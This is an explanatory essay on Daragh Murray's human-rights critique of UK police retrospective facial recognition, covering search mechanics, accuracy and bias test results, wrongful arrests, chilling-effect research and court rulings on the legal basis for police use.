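# Daragh Murray on police retrospective facial recognition and human rights law

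## What is retrospective facial recognition, and how do UK police use it?

Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) software compares a face from an existing photograph or recording with stored images. A detective with a shop-camera still of an unidentified person can search millions of police photographs and get back a list of people who look similar. All UK police forces have access to such searches, and together they run hundreds of thousands a year.

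Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, argued in a 2023 Modern Law Review article that RFR is a step change in police surveillance and that human rights law must evolve in response. He and the researcher Pete Fussey had already observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition and thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the force's use of it unlawful, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026).

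### How a search works

A search starts when police submit a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person. The image usually comes from CCTV, a mobile phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). According to the briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds the face, turns its features into a numerical template, compares this template with those of the images on file and gives each pair a similarity score.

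The software returns a list of candidates ranked by score. Two settings shape the list, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). One is the maximum number of candidates, which the laboratory assumed to be 200 for its tests, though police lists may be shorter. The other is the face-match threshold, the score below which the software discards a candidate. Without a threshold, the software fills the list however low the scores are, so a search for somebody the police have never photographed returns a list of other people.

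A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If the operator confirms a match, the investigating officer reviews it again and weighs it alongside the evidence in the case. The result counts as intelligence, not evidence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests, investigators must always look for corroboration before they act on it.

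Most searches run on the Police National Database (PND), which police forces across the UK share, though some forces also have their own systems. The PND dates from 2011. Home Office documents differ on whether it added facial search in 2013 or 2014, but the later date fits Wilding's account, in which the biometrics commissioner at the time learned in spring 2014 that the function had gone live five days earlier. The database holds custody images, which police take on arrest, so it includes people who were never charged. The Home Office puts the number of images at about 19 million, while POST puts it at 16.5 million. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people who were never charged, Wilding reports, and in 2021 a later commissioner found that forces were still holding most custody images indefinitely.

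Police use two other kinds of facial recognition. Live facial recognition (LFR) scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them at once with a watchlist. Officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match. With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone and search police images on the spot, typically because the person will not give a name or seems to have given a false one. South Wales and Gwent police had it first, and Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* lists Merseyside among several forces that now have it.

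The three differ in whom a mistake harms. When a live camera or an officer's phone misidentifies someone, that person is present and can try to prove who they are. A false match in RFR harms someone in the database rather than the unknown person in the probe image. The person harmed may live at the other end of the country and not know that a search took place.

### How much police use it

Police made 3,360 searches of the PND in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021, by Wilding's figures. The Home Office then upgraded the algorithm, and the total for 2022 was 85,000. POST gives 252,798 uses of RFR for 2024, and by late 2025 the Home Office was reporting more than 25,000 PND searches a month. In the newest count, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, or about 24,300 a month, slightly below the Home Office's figure. Of these searches, 74% returned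 at least one possible match. The count is reported in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software. Use is still growing, but much more slowly than it did after 2021.

Some of these searches solve serious crimes. South Wales Police ran CCTV images through RFR and within 48 hours arrested Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her; he is now serving a life sentence. In the foreword to *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2025), the minister credits RFR with 127 arrests after the disorder of August 2024. The factsheet gives the same number for suspects "identified", which is a weaker claim. Police have also used RFR for less serious offences, including mail theft and anti-social behaviour, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase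 use of FRT*, a trade-press article based on data obtained by the Telegraph.

Official bodies have mostly pushed for greater use of RFR. According to the same article, the inspectorate urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology and recommended requiring officers to search an investigation's images against the PND and other relevant databases before closing it. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, welcomed the recommendation.

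Those other databases matter because they include images of people with no police history. The passport database contains images of over 45 million people, and police can have it searched if the Home Office agrees. It is less clear whether they can have driving licence photos searched. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes police asking the Home Office to search either collection for them, with requests having to meet set criteria. Wilding, writing in April 2026, treats licence searches as something the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, would make possible. An earlier Biometric Update article also describes police as still pushing for these searches, so Wilding's account is probably correct for that date.

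The Home Office is also building a national facial matching service around a new algorithm from the company Idemia. In late 2025, it planned operational testing for early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and states that forces will be able to roll it out from 2027.

### Accuracy and bias

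The evidence for that description comes from the National Physical Laboratory, which tested both the algorithm now on the PND, made by Cognitec, and its Idemia successor. The laboratory used the same material for each. It had photographs of 401 volunteers, drawn from acting and extras agencies and from police cadets under 18, in four styles: custody photographs, officers' phone pictures, ordinary camera shots and selfies. It mixed reference photographs of the volunteers into about 180,000 real custody images, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. Then it ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Two rates sum up the results:

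- True positive identification rate (TPIR) = searches that return the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database.
- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database.

With no threshold, the Cognitec algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The problem arises in searches for people who are not in the database. The table gives the laboratory's figures for Cognitec. All columns after the second show false positives, broken down by the group of the person in the probe image.

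| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

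At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and it was higher for people under 42 than for older people. The differences by ethnicity, sex and age at that setting are all statistically significant, but their exact size is uncertain. A rate of 0.04% in fewer than 4,000 searches means one or two false matches, and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so precise ratios between the groups are unreliable. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 8% of the people it should have found, and 13% of the Black people it should have found.

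The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to disclose which threshold the police use, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches, if that person is on file. In the laboratory's figures, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where results differ between demographic groups. The Home Office concedes some imbalance at the operational setting, though only "in a limited set of circumstances".

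Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. Some of the lost leads would have been good ones, since a higher threshold also discards correct matches when the probe image is poor, but their number can't be worked out from the fall in matches alone.

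Who is falsely matched also depends on whom police search for, because false candidates tend to share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image. The laboratory found that the mix of probe images can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's own bias. False matches were still very uneven relative to arrests when it recalculated its results, at a threshold of 0.70, as if the probe images followed the pattern of arrests. Black women made up 9% of the false matches at the top of the list but about 1% of arrests in the counts the laboratory used, while white men made up 29% of those false matches and 69% of arrests.

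Idemia's algorithm did far better. It put the right person first every time, and at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 (its scores use a different scale) it made no errors of either kind for any group. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows that differences between groups reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, for instance, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although only the differences by age were statistically significant at that setting. The algorithm is therefore "without bias" at certain settings on this set of pictures.

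The test images were sharp and mostly well posed. Poorer images shift the scores, and the laboratory notes that the threshold may then need tuning. The PND is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each probe image is compared with many more strangers who might look similar. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests leaves later changes to the settings to the police, as a matter of operational policy. After what happened in 2024, that discretion is a reason to be cautious about how long a strict setting would last.

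### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

The laboratory did not test the human checks that the Home Office and the police rely on to catch the software's mistakes. Those checks failed to protect Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026. Wilding reports that two officers arrested him at his door for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, where he had never been. He had been at work when the burglary happened. He spent 10 hours in a cell before officers from Thames Valley Police came to interview him. When he asked whether the man in their picture looked like him, they laughed at how little he did. The suspect on the CCTV footage appeared at least ten years younger, according to Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* (2026).

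Choudhury was in the database because of an earlier mistake. By his account, somebody attacked him on a night out in 2021, and police mistook him for a suspect and photographed him. They released him without charge and kept the picture.

Thames Valley Police later wrote to him that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest. The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had made their own assessment of the images. This defence is odd because, if officers did compare the two faces, the safeguard worked as designed and still let through a match that the interviewing officers found laughable.

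In another case, South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom its officers had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd on a list of candidates. In the laboratory's tests, the right person ranked first or second whenever the software could read the face. Results will be worse with blurred street footage, but ranking 32nd is still weak grounds for suspecting someone.

How often this happens is unknown. The inspectorate examined RFR in 2026 and published its findings that November. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, the inspectors found that some investigators did not know RFR results were only intelligence, and some acted on possible matches without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, relying too heavily on RFR led to inappropriate action.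 Users had also submitted probe images that were blurred or showed several faces. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch added that police were failing to log their use of RFR, in which case a person may become a suspect and never learn why.

### Article 8

Wrongful arrest is the most visible harm a search can cause, but even a search that identifies the right person raises a question of human rights law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 requires UK public bodies, including the police, to observe it. The right is qualified, so the state may interfere with it under certain conditions. Courts assess a complaint in four steps.

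The first question is whether there is any interference with people's rights. The Home Office accepts in its consultation that any use of people's biometric data interferes with their rights to some degree, and that this can extend to others whose faces are in the database being searched. The seriousness of the interference is still open to argument, and much of the later analysis depends on it.

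The second step is to ask whether the interference is "in accordance with the law". It must have a legal basis that is accessible to the public, foreseeable in its effects and guarded against arbitrary use. A practice that fails this test breaches Article 8, however useful it is. The government maintains that the police already have such a basis in a combination of common law powers, statutes and guidance. It also plans a dedicated statutory framework, which it announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

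Next, the aim must be one of those listed in the Article. These include the prevention of disorder or crime, so the police seldom have difficulty with this step.

The last test is whether the interference is "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate to its aim. The seriousness of the interference has to be weighed against what the police stand to gain. A search for a man who attacked a woman near a bus stop could pass this test and a search for someone who stole a parcel could fail it, even if both use the same software and the same 19 million photographs.

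## Why does Murray call it a step change, and what harm does he see?

Proportionality depends on how much harm a search does, and Murray thinks that governments and courts are likely to underestimate the harm of surveillance. According to the abstract of Murray (2023), in *Police Use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology*, the article makes four contributions:

1. It sets out the surveillance capability that RFR gives the police.
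2. It examines the harm to human rights, with an emphasis on chilling effects, which are changes people make to their lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of being watched. It also raises the possibility of "compound human rights harm".
3. It challenges the assumption that the common law and police forces' own policies may satisfy the "in accordance with the law" test, and it evaluates those policies.
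4. It takes apart the necessity test, asking how police could present evidence for using RFR, how to identify the harm, and whether the test as courts now apply it is adequate.

This account of Murray's views is based on that abstract and his other work, not the article's full text. The two legal arguments depend on the first two points, because a modest new tool with modest effects would hardly require human rights law to evolve.

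### Two kinds of search

The abstract does not describe the capability, but Murray's earlier writing gives a good idea of it. In a 2019 blog post for the University of Essex, he wrote that police who connected facial recognition to a city's CCTV could follow one person across the city and use machine learning to build a detailed record of that person's daily life. He was writing about LFR, which he also called a "step-change". Stored footage suits this purpose at least as well, because police do not have to decide in advance whom to follow. A campaigner quoted by Pradeep (2022), in *‘Unlawful and unethical’*, said police with RFR can "turn back the clock" to see where someone has been, and with whom, over months or years.

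Police can therefore use RFR for two very different searches. They can try to identify an unknown face from a crime scene, or look for every appearance of a known face in stored footage.

Suppose, for example, that a camera films a woman breaking a shop window, and police search custody images with a still from the footage. If the search works, they learn her name and whatever is in her police record. They already knew where and when she was filmed, and the search tells them nothing new about her movements or her friends.

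Suppose police search 90 days of footage from 50 cameras for the face of a union organiser whose name they know. The software finds her 140 times. Most weekday mornings she is at the same station, which suggests where she lives or works. On Tuesday evenings she enters a building where an addiction support group meets. She went to two demonstrations. In 25 of the clips she is with the same man, whom the police don't recognise, so they run his face against the custody images and get his name.

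Mistakes could also do harm by placing the organiser at a demonstration she never attended. If each camera in the example films 10,000 faces a day, the software makes 45 million comparisons. An error rate of one in a million would then add 45 false sightings to the 140 real ones.

UK police routinely use the PND to find the name of an unknown person in an image, and this use is well documented. There is much less evidence that they search stored footage for a known face. According to Pradeep, the Metropolitan Police bought an RFR system in 2021 that could process old images from CCTV and social media, but that description fits either kind of search. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force's commissioner also plans more AI analysis of CCTV footage, though such analysis might not involve faces.

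Searching for the name of an unknown person is a much faster version of leafing through albums of police photographs, although nobody could leaf through millions of them. Searching footage for a known face replaces a surveillance team, and can also trace a person's movements from last month, which no team could do afterwards. The case for a step change is therefore strongest for this second kind of search, which UK police are not clearly documented as running. But *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) argues that states should assess the harm of a surveillance tool before they deploy it. On that view, what the software makes possible is relevant even if police have not yet done it.

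### Chilling effects and compound harm

The organiser in the example has done nothing unlawful, and the police may never act on what they find. The harm that most concerns Murray can occur without any search, if the organiser stays at home because she has learned that one is possible.

According to *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), which Murray co-wrote, the term "chilling effect" first appeared in American court cases of the McCarthy era and has no agreed definition. The effect can be welcome, such as when the law deters people from hate speech, but it is worrying when it deters them from activities that a democracy normally protects. People may be deterred without any threat of punishment, because they don't want to attract the state's attention. The effect can also be partial, as when someone still goes to a meeting but says less there.

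In his 2019 post, Murray explained that anonymity in public is valuable because it lets people try out ideas, political views or aspects of their sexuality without fear of being found out or facing consequences. RFR threatens this in a way that LFR does not. A person who sees a police camera van can take another street, but nobody can avoid a search that police may run next year on footage recorded today. In *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (2026), Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, makes a similar point about stored data in general, calling it a latent threat that authorities can use against people at any moment.

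Murray does not define "compound human rights harm" in his abstract, but it naturally reads as harm to several rights that adds up. Romero uses almost the same phrase in that sense when she summarises a study she wrote with Murray and Fussey. She argues that surveillance tools work together as an "ecosystem" whose effects build up over time and damage privacy, expression, assembly, association and political participation at once. Anyone who considered only the organiser's privacy would therefore miss most of the harm. If she stays away from a demonstration, she gives up some of her freedom of expression and assembly. If colleagues stop meeting her because they don't want to appear in the same footage, their freedom of association suffers as well, although the police never searched for them.

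Some of the harm may also be too gradual to notice. Rautenberg and Murray (2024), in *Making Tangible the Long-Term Harm Linked to the Chilling Effects of AI-enabled Surveillance*, argue that chilling effects push people towards the mainstream and slowly reduce the space for personal and political development. They argue that human rights law has no good way to conceptualise this cumulative harm, so it cannot accurately weigh AI surveillance's harms against its benefits. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) makes a similar argument about social progress, citing the recent acceptance of same-sex relationships. Such changes tend to start with people whose behaviour most of their neighbours disapprove of, and who have the most to fear from a record of where they go.

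To describe the harm, Rautenberg and Murray compare three philosophical accounts of human flourishing, or what makes a life go well. Aristotelian naturalism is based on what is good for human beings given their nature, the life-satisfaction approach on how satisfied people are with their lives, and the capabilities approach on what people are really able to do and be. Rautenberg and Murray conclude that the capabilities approach is the most promising but still has to be made usable.

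Their preference for measuring capabilities rather than satisfaction makes sense. A person who gave up politics after years of caution may be content, so a measure of satisfaction would show no loss. A measure of capabilities would show one, because she can no longer safely take part in politics. But the difficult part is unfinished, because a judge would need to know how much lost capability, spread thinly over how many people, outweighs an arrest for robbery.

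### What the interviews found

Most of Murray's own evidence comes from interviews he and his colleagues conducted with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, all of whom had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewees were opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists, all involved in holding their governments to account. The researchers asked about concrete experiences and what people did differently afterwards, then looked for common themes. They write that most interviewees in both countries described similar effects, but they did not count how many people reported each one.

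Many interviewees censored themselves. One Ugandan said "now I have to talk in parables" after broadcasters persuaded them to tone down their television appearances. A Zimbabwean artist had turned away paying clients for fear of clashing with the authorities. People also avoided anyone they thought the state was watching, and one Ugandan believed that even embassies were keeping their distance. Political groups lost the trust they needed to organise. A Zimbabwean activist described replacing big demonstrations with small ones among trusted friends.

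These accounts describe real events, so they are more informative than answers to hypothetical questions. But the loss of trust came from interviewees' suspicion that there were informers in their own groups, which has little to do with cameras. Facial recognition might not have the same effect. The paper by Stevens and colleagues adds detail on Zimbabwe, but it is not independent confirmation. It seems to draw on the same interviews, since the line in its title also appears in the larger study.

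Murray has also led interviews that initially focused on police surveillance. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI in surveillance*, early findings included reduced trust within communities and a reluctance to take part in politics, and Murray recommends a moratorium on practices such as police facial recognition until researchers complete comprehensive studies. The university does not say how many interviews there were or in which country they took place. The findings are so similar to those from Uganda and Zimbabwe that they may come from the same people, so they can't be treated as British evidence.

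The broadest study is *Pushed into the Shadows* (2026), which Murray and Fussey wrote with Romero. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, the study draws on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all of them targets of digital surveillance. The researchers found serious chilling effects in both democratic and authoritarian states, even where people only suspected surveillance. Some people withdrew from activities, while others switched to encrypted channels or softened their language.

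Organisations changed too. Romero (2026) reports in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* that some deleted their websites and archives to protect staff. Many spent money on digital security that they would otherwise have spent on their work. Others relabelled human rights work as neutral "aid", according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*, which summarises the report Romero presented to the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026.

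The study is good evidence that these effects occur in many states, but it averaged fewer than two participants per state, so it is weak evidence of how common they are in any one state. It also doesn't show how people react if they have never been a target, and most people in Britain never have been.

### Does the evidence carry over to Britain?

People in Zimbabwe had good reason for the fears they described, since political opponents there face detention, torture and forced disappearance. A British protester has much less to fear from being identified and may well behave differently. Murray and colleagues concede that it is unclear how strong the effect would be in less authoritarian states. They expect it to depend on legal safeguards, how strongly people oppose the status quo, and how much surveillance influences government decisions about individuals.

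Still, they think similar effects are likely everywhere, to differing degrees, because chilling effects come from fear and are strongest among people who feel at odds with their state. They cite British research in support. In a study of the policing of anti-fracking protests by Gilmore and colleagues (2020), one interviewee said that police filming had left local people with strong views too scared to get involved. Some third parties, such as people who had let protesters camp on their land, withdrew their support after police contacted them.

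Other British work suggests a milder effect. Stephens Griffin (2020) studied environmental activists targeted by undercover police and found fear and paranoia, but the activists did not give up completely. Stevens and colleagues report that Stephens Griffin therefore prefers the word "derailing" to "chilling". Brough, Jensen and Albrecht (2025), in *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement*, found activists torn between openness and secrecy. Surveillance does seem to change how some British protesters behave, but officers filming at close range and infiltrators in a group are very different from a database search that nobody notices.

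None of this research isolates the effect of RFR. Murray and colleagues think it would be a mistake to try, because states combine many techniques and studying one alone takes it out of context. Computer Weekly reports that the UN study makes the same point, that the people targeted experience facial recognition at a protest and spyware on a journalist's phone as parts of one system. This is probably right about how people experience surveillance, but it makes it harder to decide what to do about RFR. If the fear comes from all these techniques together, restricting RFR might leave most of it in place. But a government that required proof of each tool's separate harm could approve them all, since each adds only a little to the existing fear.

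Other researchers have come closer to showing cause and effect. Some compared Google searches and Wikipedia page views before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, but Murray and his co-authors find this work too narrow because it reveals little about the wider consequences. Stevens and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had just read about government surveillance were less likely to share opinions they thought were in the minority. A similar experiment could test RFR directly by telling half of the participants that police can search stored footage for their faces, then asking everyone whether they would go to a demonstration.

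The public's broad acceptance of RFR may seem to count against Murray's argument. In January 2025, the Home Office surveyed a random sample of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). RFR was the most accepted type of facial recognition, with 97% finding it at least sometimes acceptable, compared with 88% for LFR to find suspects and 84% for operator-initiated searches. Only 1% thought RFR was never acceptable, though only 36% thought it always was.

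However, respondents read about police using the technology to find out someone's name, so the results in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* don't measure support for searching months of footage for a known person. Approval is also compatible with a chilling effect, since someone can be glad that police identify burglars this way and still skip a march.

The Home Office asked about changes in behaviour only for LFR. Two thirds of respondents said that live cameras would not affect whether they entered an area, and 8% said they would be more willing to go there. But 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time in it, and another 4% would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away or consider it. Respondents may not act on these intentions, but about a fifth of those surveyed in a democracy expressed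 them, which gives some support to Murray's view that chilling effects are not confined to repressive states.

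## Do common law powers and police policies provide a sufficient legal basis?

No specific legislation governs police use of facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Police rely instead on general common law powers, broader statutes such as the Data Protection Act 2018, and forces' own policies. Murray's article challenges the assumption that the common law and these policies may satisfy the "in accordance with the law" test. The harm he describes is relevant to this test as well as to proportionality, because courts demand more precise rules for more intrusive methods.

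### Where the power comes from

To pass the test, a police practice must have some basis in domestic law, and that law must be good enough to protect people from arbitrary decisions.

The police can easily satisfy the first part. Their common law duty to prevent and detect crime gives them the power to collect and store information. In 2019 the High Court considered how this applies to LFR, in a case Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. Holgate and Farbey (2026), reviewing the earlier cases in a later High Court judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, say the 2019 court held that police may make reasonable use of anyone's photograph to investigate crime. Police need a specific statute only for "intrusive methods", such as entering a property or taking a DNA swab. The 2019 case concerned live cameras, but the reasoning fits RFR at least as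 well, since probe images and custody images are both photographs.

This reasoning is open to challenge because it treats a method as intrusive only if it is physically intrusive. Police could use RFR to reconstruct three months of the union organiser's life without entering her home or touching her, so on this view they would need no specific statute. No higher court has had to decide the point for facial recognition, because Bridges did not dispute it on appeal and the claimants in the 2026 case accepted it.

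### What the policies have to supply

The common law duty to prevent crime doesn't specify when police may search for a face, or whose face they may search for, so policies have to fill that gap. The courts accept policies in place of a statute as long as they operate within a framework of law and can be enforced effectively. They must be accessible, so that people can find and understand them. They must also be foreseeable, with rules clear enough to prevent decisions based on whim or malice. The Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption explained that the reach of a power must not be "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it".

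In a 1984 case about telephone tapping, the European Court of Human Rights said that foreseeability requires the law to give the public an adequate idea of when, and on what conditions, the state may act in secret. It thought the risk of arbitrary use was especially clear when the state does so. But it accepted that people need not be able to predict when the authorities will listen to their calls. In 2000 the court ruled against Romania over secret intelligence files. Romanian law set no limits on what the intelligence service could record, about whom, in what circumstances, by what procedure or for how long.

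An unpublished policy fails the accessibility requirement, however careful its contents, because nobody outside the force can check the rules. Murray made this criticism of police RFR in comments to the newspaper iNews in 2023. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, he was concerned that forces might be breaching their legal obligations by not publishing how and when they used the technology. He also questioned their "respect for the court system".

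A published policy can still be an insufficient legal basis if it lets officers act on instinct. In 2010 the European Court rejected the UK's counter-terrorism stop-and-search powers because officers could stop people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a similar power against knife crime. Under that power, a senior officer needed evidence to authorise searches, which could take place only in a defined area for a limited time, and the police had to record their reasons.

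### Why South Wales Police lost

Bridges lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal judges found two gaps in the rules for LFR, which they called the "who question" and the "where question".

South Wales Police could put suspects and people wanted on a warrant on a watchlist, and the court did not object to those categories. But the force could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean almost anyone, and it had no criteria for choosing where to put the cameras. In effect, its policies and data protection law required only that a deployment be necessary for a proper law enforcement purpose. The court held that this gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

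The judgment was still fairly generous to the police. The court did not require a statute or even a national policy, and it declined to say what a better local policy should contain. It also rejected Bridges's argument that the force had acted disproportionately. The judges thought that the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist was negligible, and that it did not matter more because many other people experienced it too.

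Joe Purshouse and Liz Campbell criticised the ruling on this ground in *Automated Facial Recognition and Policing* (2022), arguing that police could make small changes to the rules and carry on much as before. Later events in London give their criticism some support.

### Why the Metropolitan Police won

In February 2024 a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people at risk of violence, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right man, but they made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued that May.

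The Metropolitan Police replaced its policy in September 2024 and later paid Thompson a settlement, so the court never ruled on the policy in force when officers stopped him. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* presents the new policy, which dropped broad categories such as "associates" of people already on a watchlist, as an achievement of the lawsuit. But Holgate and Farbey note that the force had decided on a review in March, two months before the claim. The lawsuit therefore can't have started the process, though the prospect of litigation may have helped.

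The claimants then challenged the new policy and lost on 21 April 2026. The policy allows LFR only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or missing person will be present. It lists who can go on each kind of watchlist. An authorising officer must also decide that the deployment is proportionate, taking account of any chilling effect on protest. The judges held that these limits together settled the questions that South Wales Police had left open.

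The main dispute was about crime hotspots. The force divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. A hexagon can count as a hotspot if it is in the top quarter of its police command area for crime, or for the rate at which crime is rising. Officers may use "operational experience" as well as data in assessing this. The claimants thought this too subjective, but the judges disagreed because they took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of London, applied to a specific criterion, rather than one officer's hunch.

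Big Brother Watch complains that the definition still covers the vast majority of the city. This is plausible because, although one hexagon covers only about 0.1 square kilometres, the policy also allows cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. If that distance is measured from the hexagon's edges, an isolated hotspot makes an area of about 0.75 square kilometres eligible, or about seven times its own size. The court refused to admit the claimants' expert evidence on how much of London was eligible, because the answer would not have settled the legal question. A very broad power can still have a sufficient legal basis if rules, rather than individual officers, determine its use.

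The ruling is therefore not a general endorsement of LFR. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and they barely developed the point about racial discrimination. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls the limited argument on discrimination a missed opportunity and concludes that the legal analysis of LFR is still incomplete. Thompson says he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal, but it is not yet clear whether the Court of Appeal will hear the case.

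### What the rulings mean for a search nobody sees

Together, the two cases give a fair idea of what a court would want from an RFR policy, although neither was about RFR. The table lists the Metropolitan Police's answers for LFR beside the equivalent questions for RFR.

| Question | The force's LFR policy | What an RFR policy would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Hotspots, protective security, specific intelligence | Which kinds of investigation justify a search |
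| Who? | Listed categories for each watchlist | Whose face can be the probe image, and whose pictures police can search |
| Where? | In or near a hotspot or protected site, or where a sought person is likely to be | Which databases, or which cameras' footage and from which dates |
| How do people find out? | Notices online and signs on the street | Published rules, and perhaps a notice to those affected afterwards |

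A force could answer all these questions in a policy of a few pages, without waiting for Parliament. The two rulings therefore count against the view that policies can never be enough. They do not show that forces' current RFR policies are good enough. A policy that merely allowed searches "for a policing purpose" would have the same flaw as the one in *Bridges*.

A court might also want stricter rules for RFR than for LFR. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal placed LFR somewhere between keeping photographs and intelligence notes on a database, and keeping fingerprints and DNA. Holgate and Farbey kept it there. They stressed that LFR is not covert, and that the police hold no data in advance on passers-by who are not on a watchlist and have no interest in them. RFR differs on the first two points. The people in the database get no sign that a search is under way, and the police already hold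 their pictures, in some cases years after releasing them without charge.

RFR also lacks a safeguard that the Court of Appeal called "crucial", the almost instant deletion of data on people who do not match, before any officer can look at it. In a retrospective search, an operator sees pictures of people other than the person sought, and those pictures stay on file for the next search.

The police would have a reasonable reply for an ordinary search of custody images. An operator's glance at an old photograph affects the person in it very little, and the Court of Appeal has held that such small effects cannot be added together to make a serious one. That reply is much weaker when the police search stored footage for a known face. They would then be very interested in the person, and the search would produce a record of where she had been. The Romanian case about secret files would be a closer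 comparison than the cases about LFR. But the 2026 judgment gives no direct guidance, because covert use was outside the claim and the judges declined to speculate about linking LFR to CCTV networks.

Enforcement is a further weakness. Thompson could sue because officers stopped him in the street. But if a person's face appears in a list of candidates and the operator rejects it, that person will never know there was anything to complain about. If forces also fail to log their searches, as Big Brother Watch alleges, an auditor could not find the breach either. Forces' slow response to the 2012 ruling on custody images gives little reason to trust them to correct themselves.

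Even a clear and well-enforced policy might do little to limit searches. Lord Sumption pointed out that a rule requiring officials to act in every case does not necessarily give them excessive discretion, though it may be disproportionate. The police inspectorate recommended mandatory searches, which would make RFR more predictable, and so easier to defend under the legality test, but would also greatly increase the number of searches. The legality test can prevent arbitrary searches, such as an officer looking for a personal enemy, but it doesn't determine whether police should search 19 million photographs to find a parcel thief.

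### From a patchwork to a statute

The government does not accept that the police lack a legal basis. In its November 2026 announcement, the Home Office maintained that legal requirements already exist but described them as a "vast patchwork" in need of a clear and consistent set of laws. That position is coherent, since law can be adequate and still be hard to follow. But one aim in the Home Office's *Options assessment* is a framework that is accessible and lets the public foresee how police will use the technology. This is a little awkward for the government, because existing law must already be accessible and foreseeable to provide a sufficient legal basis.

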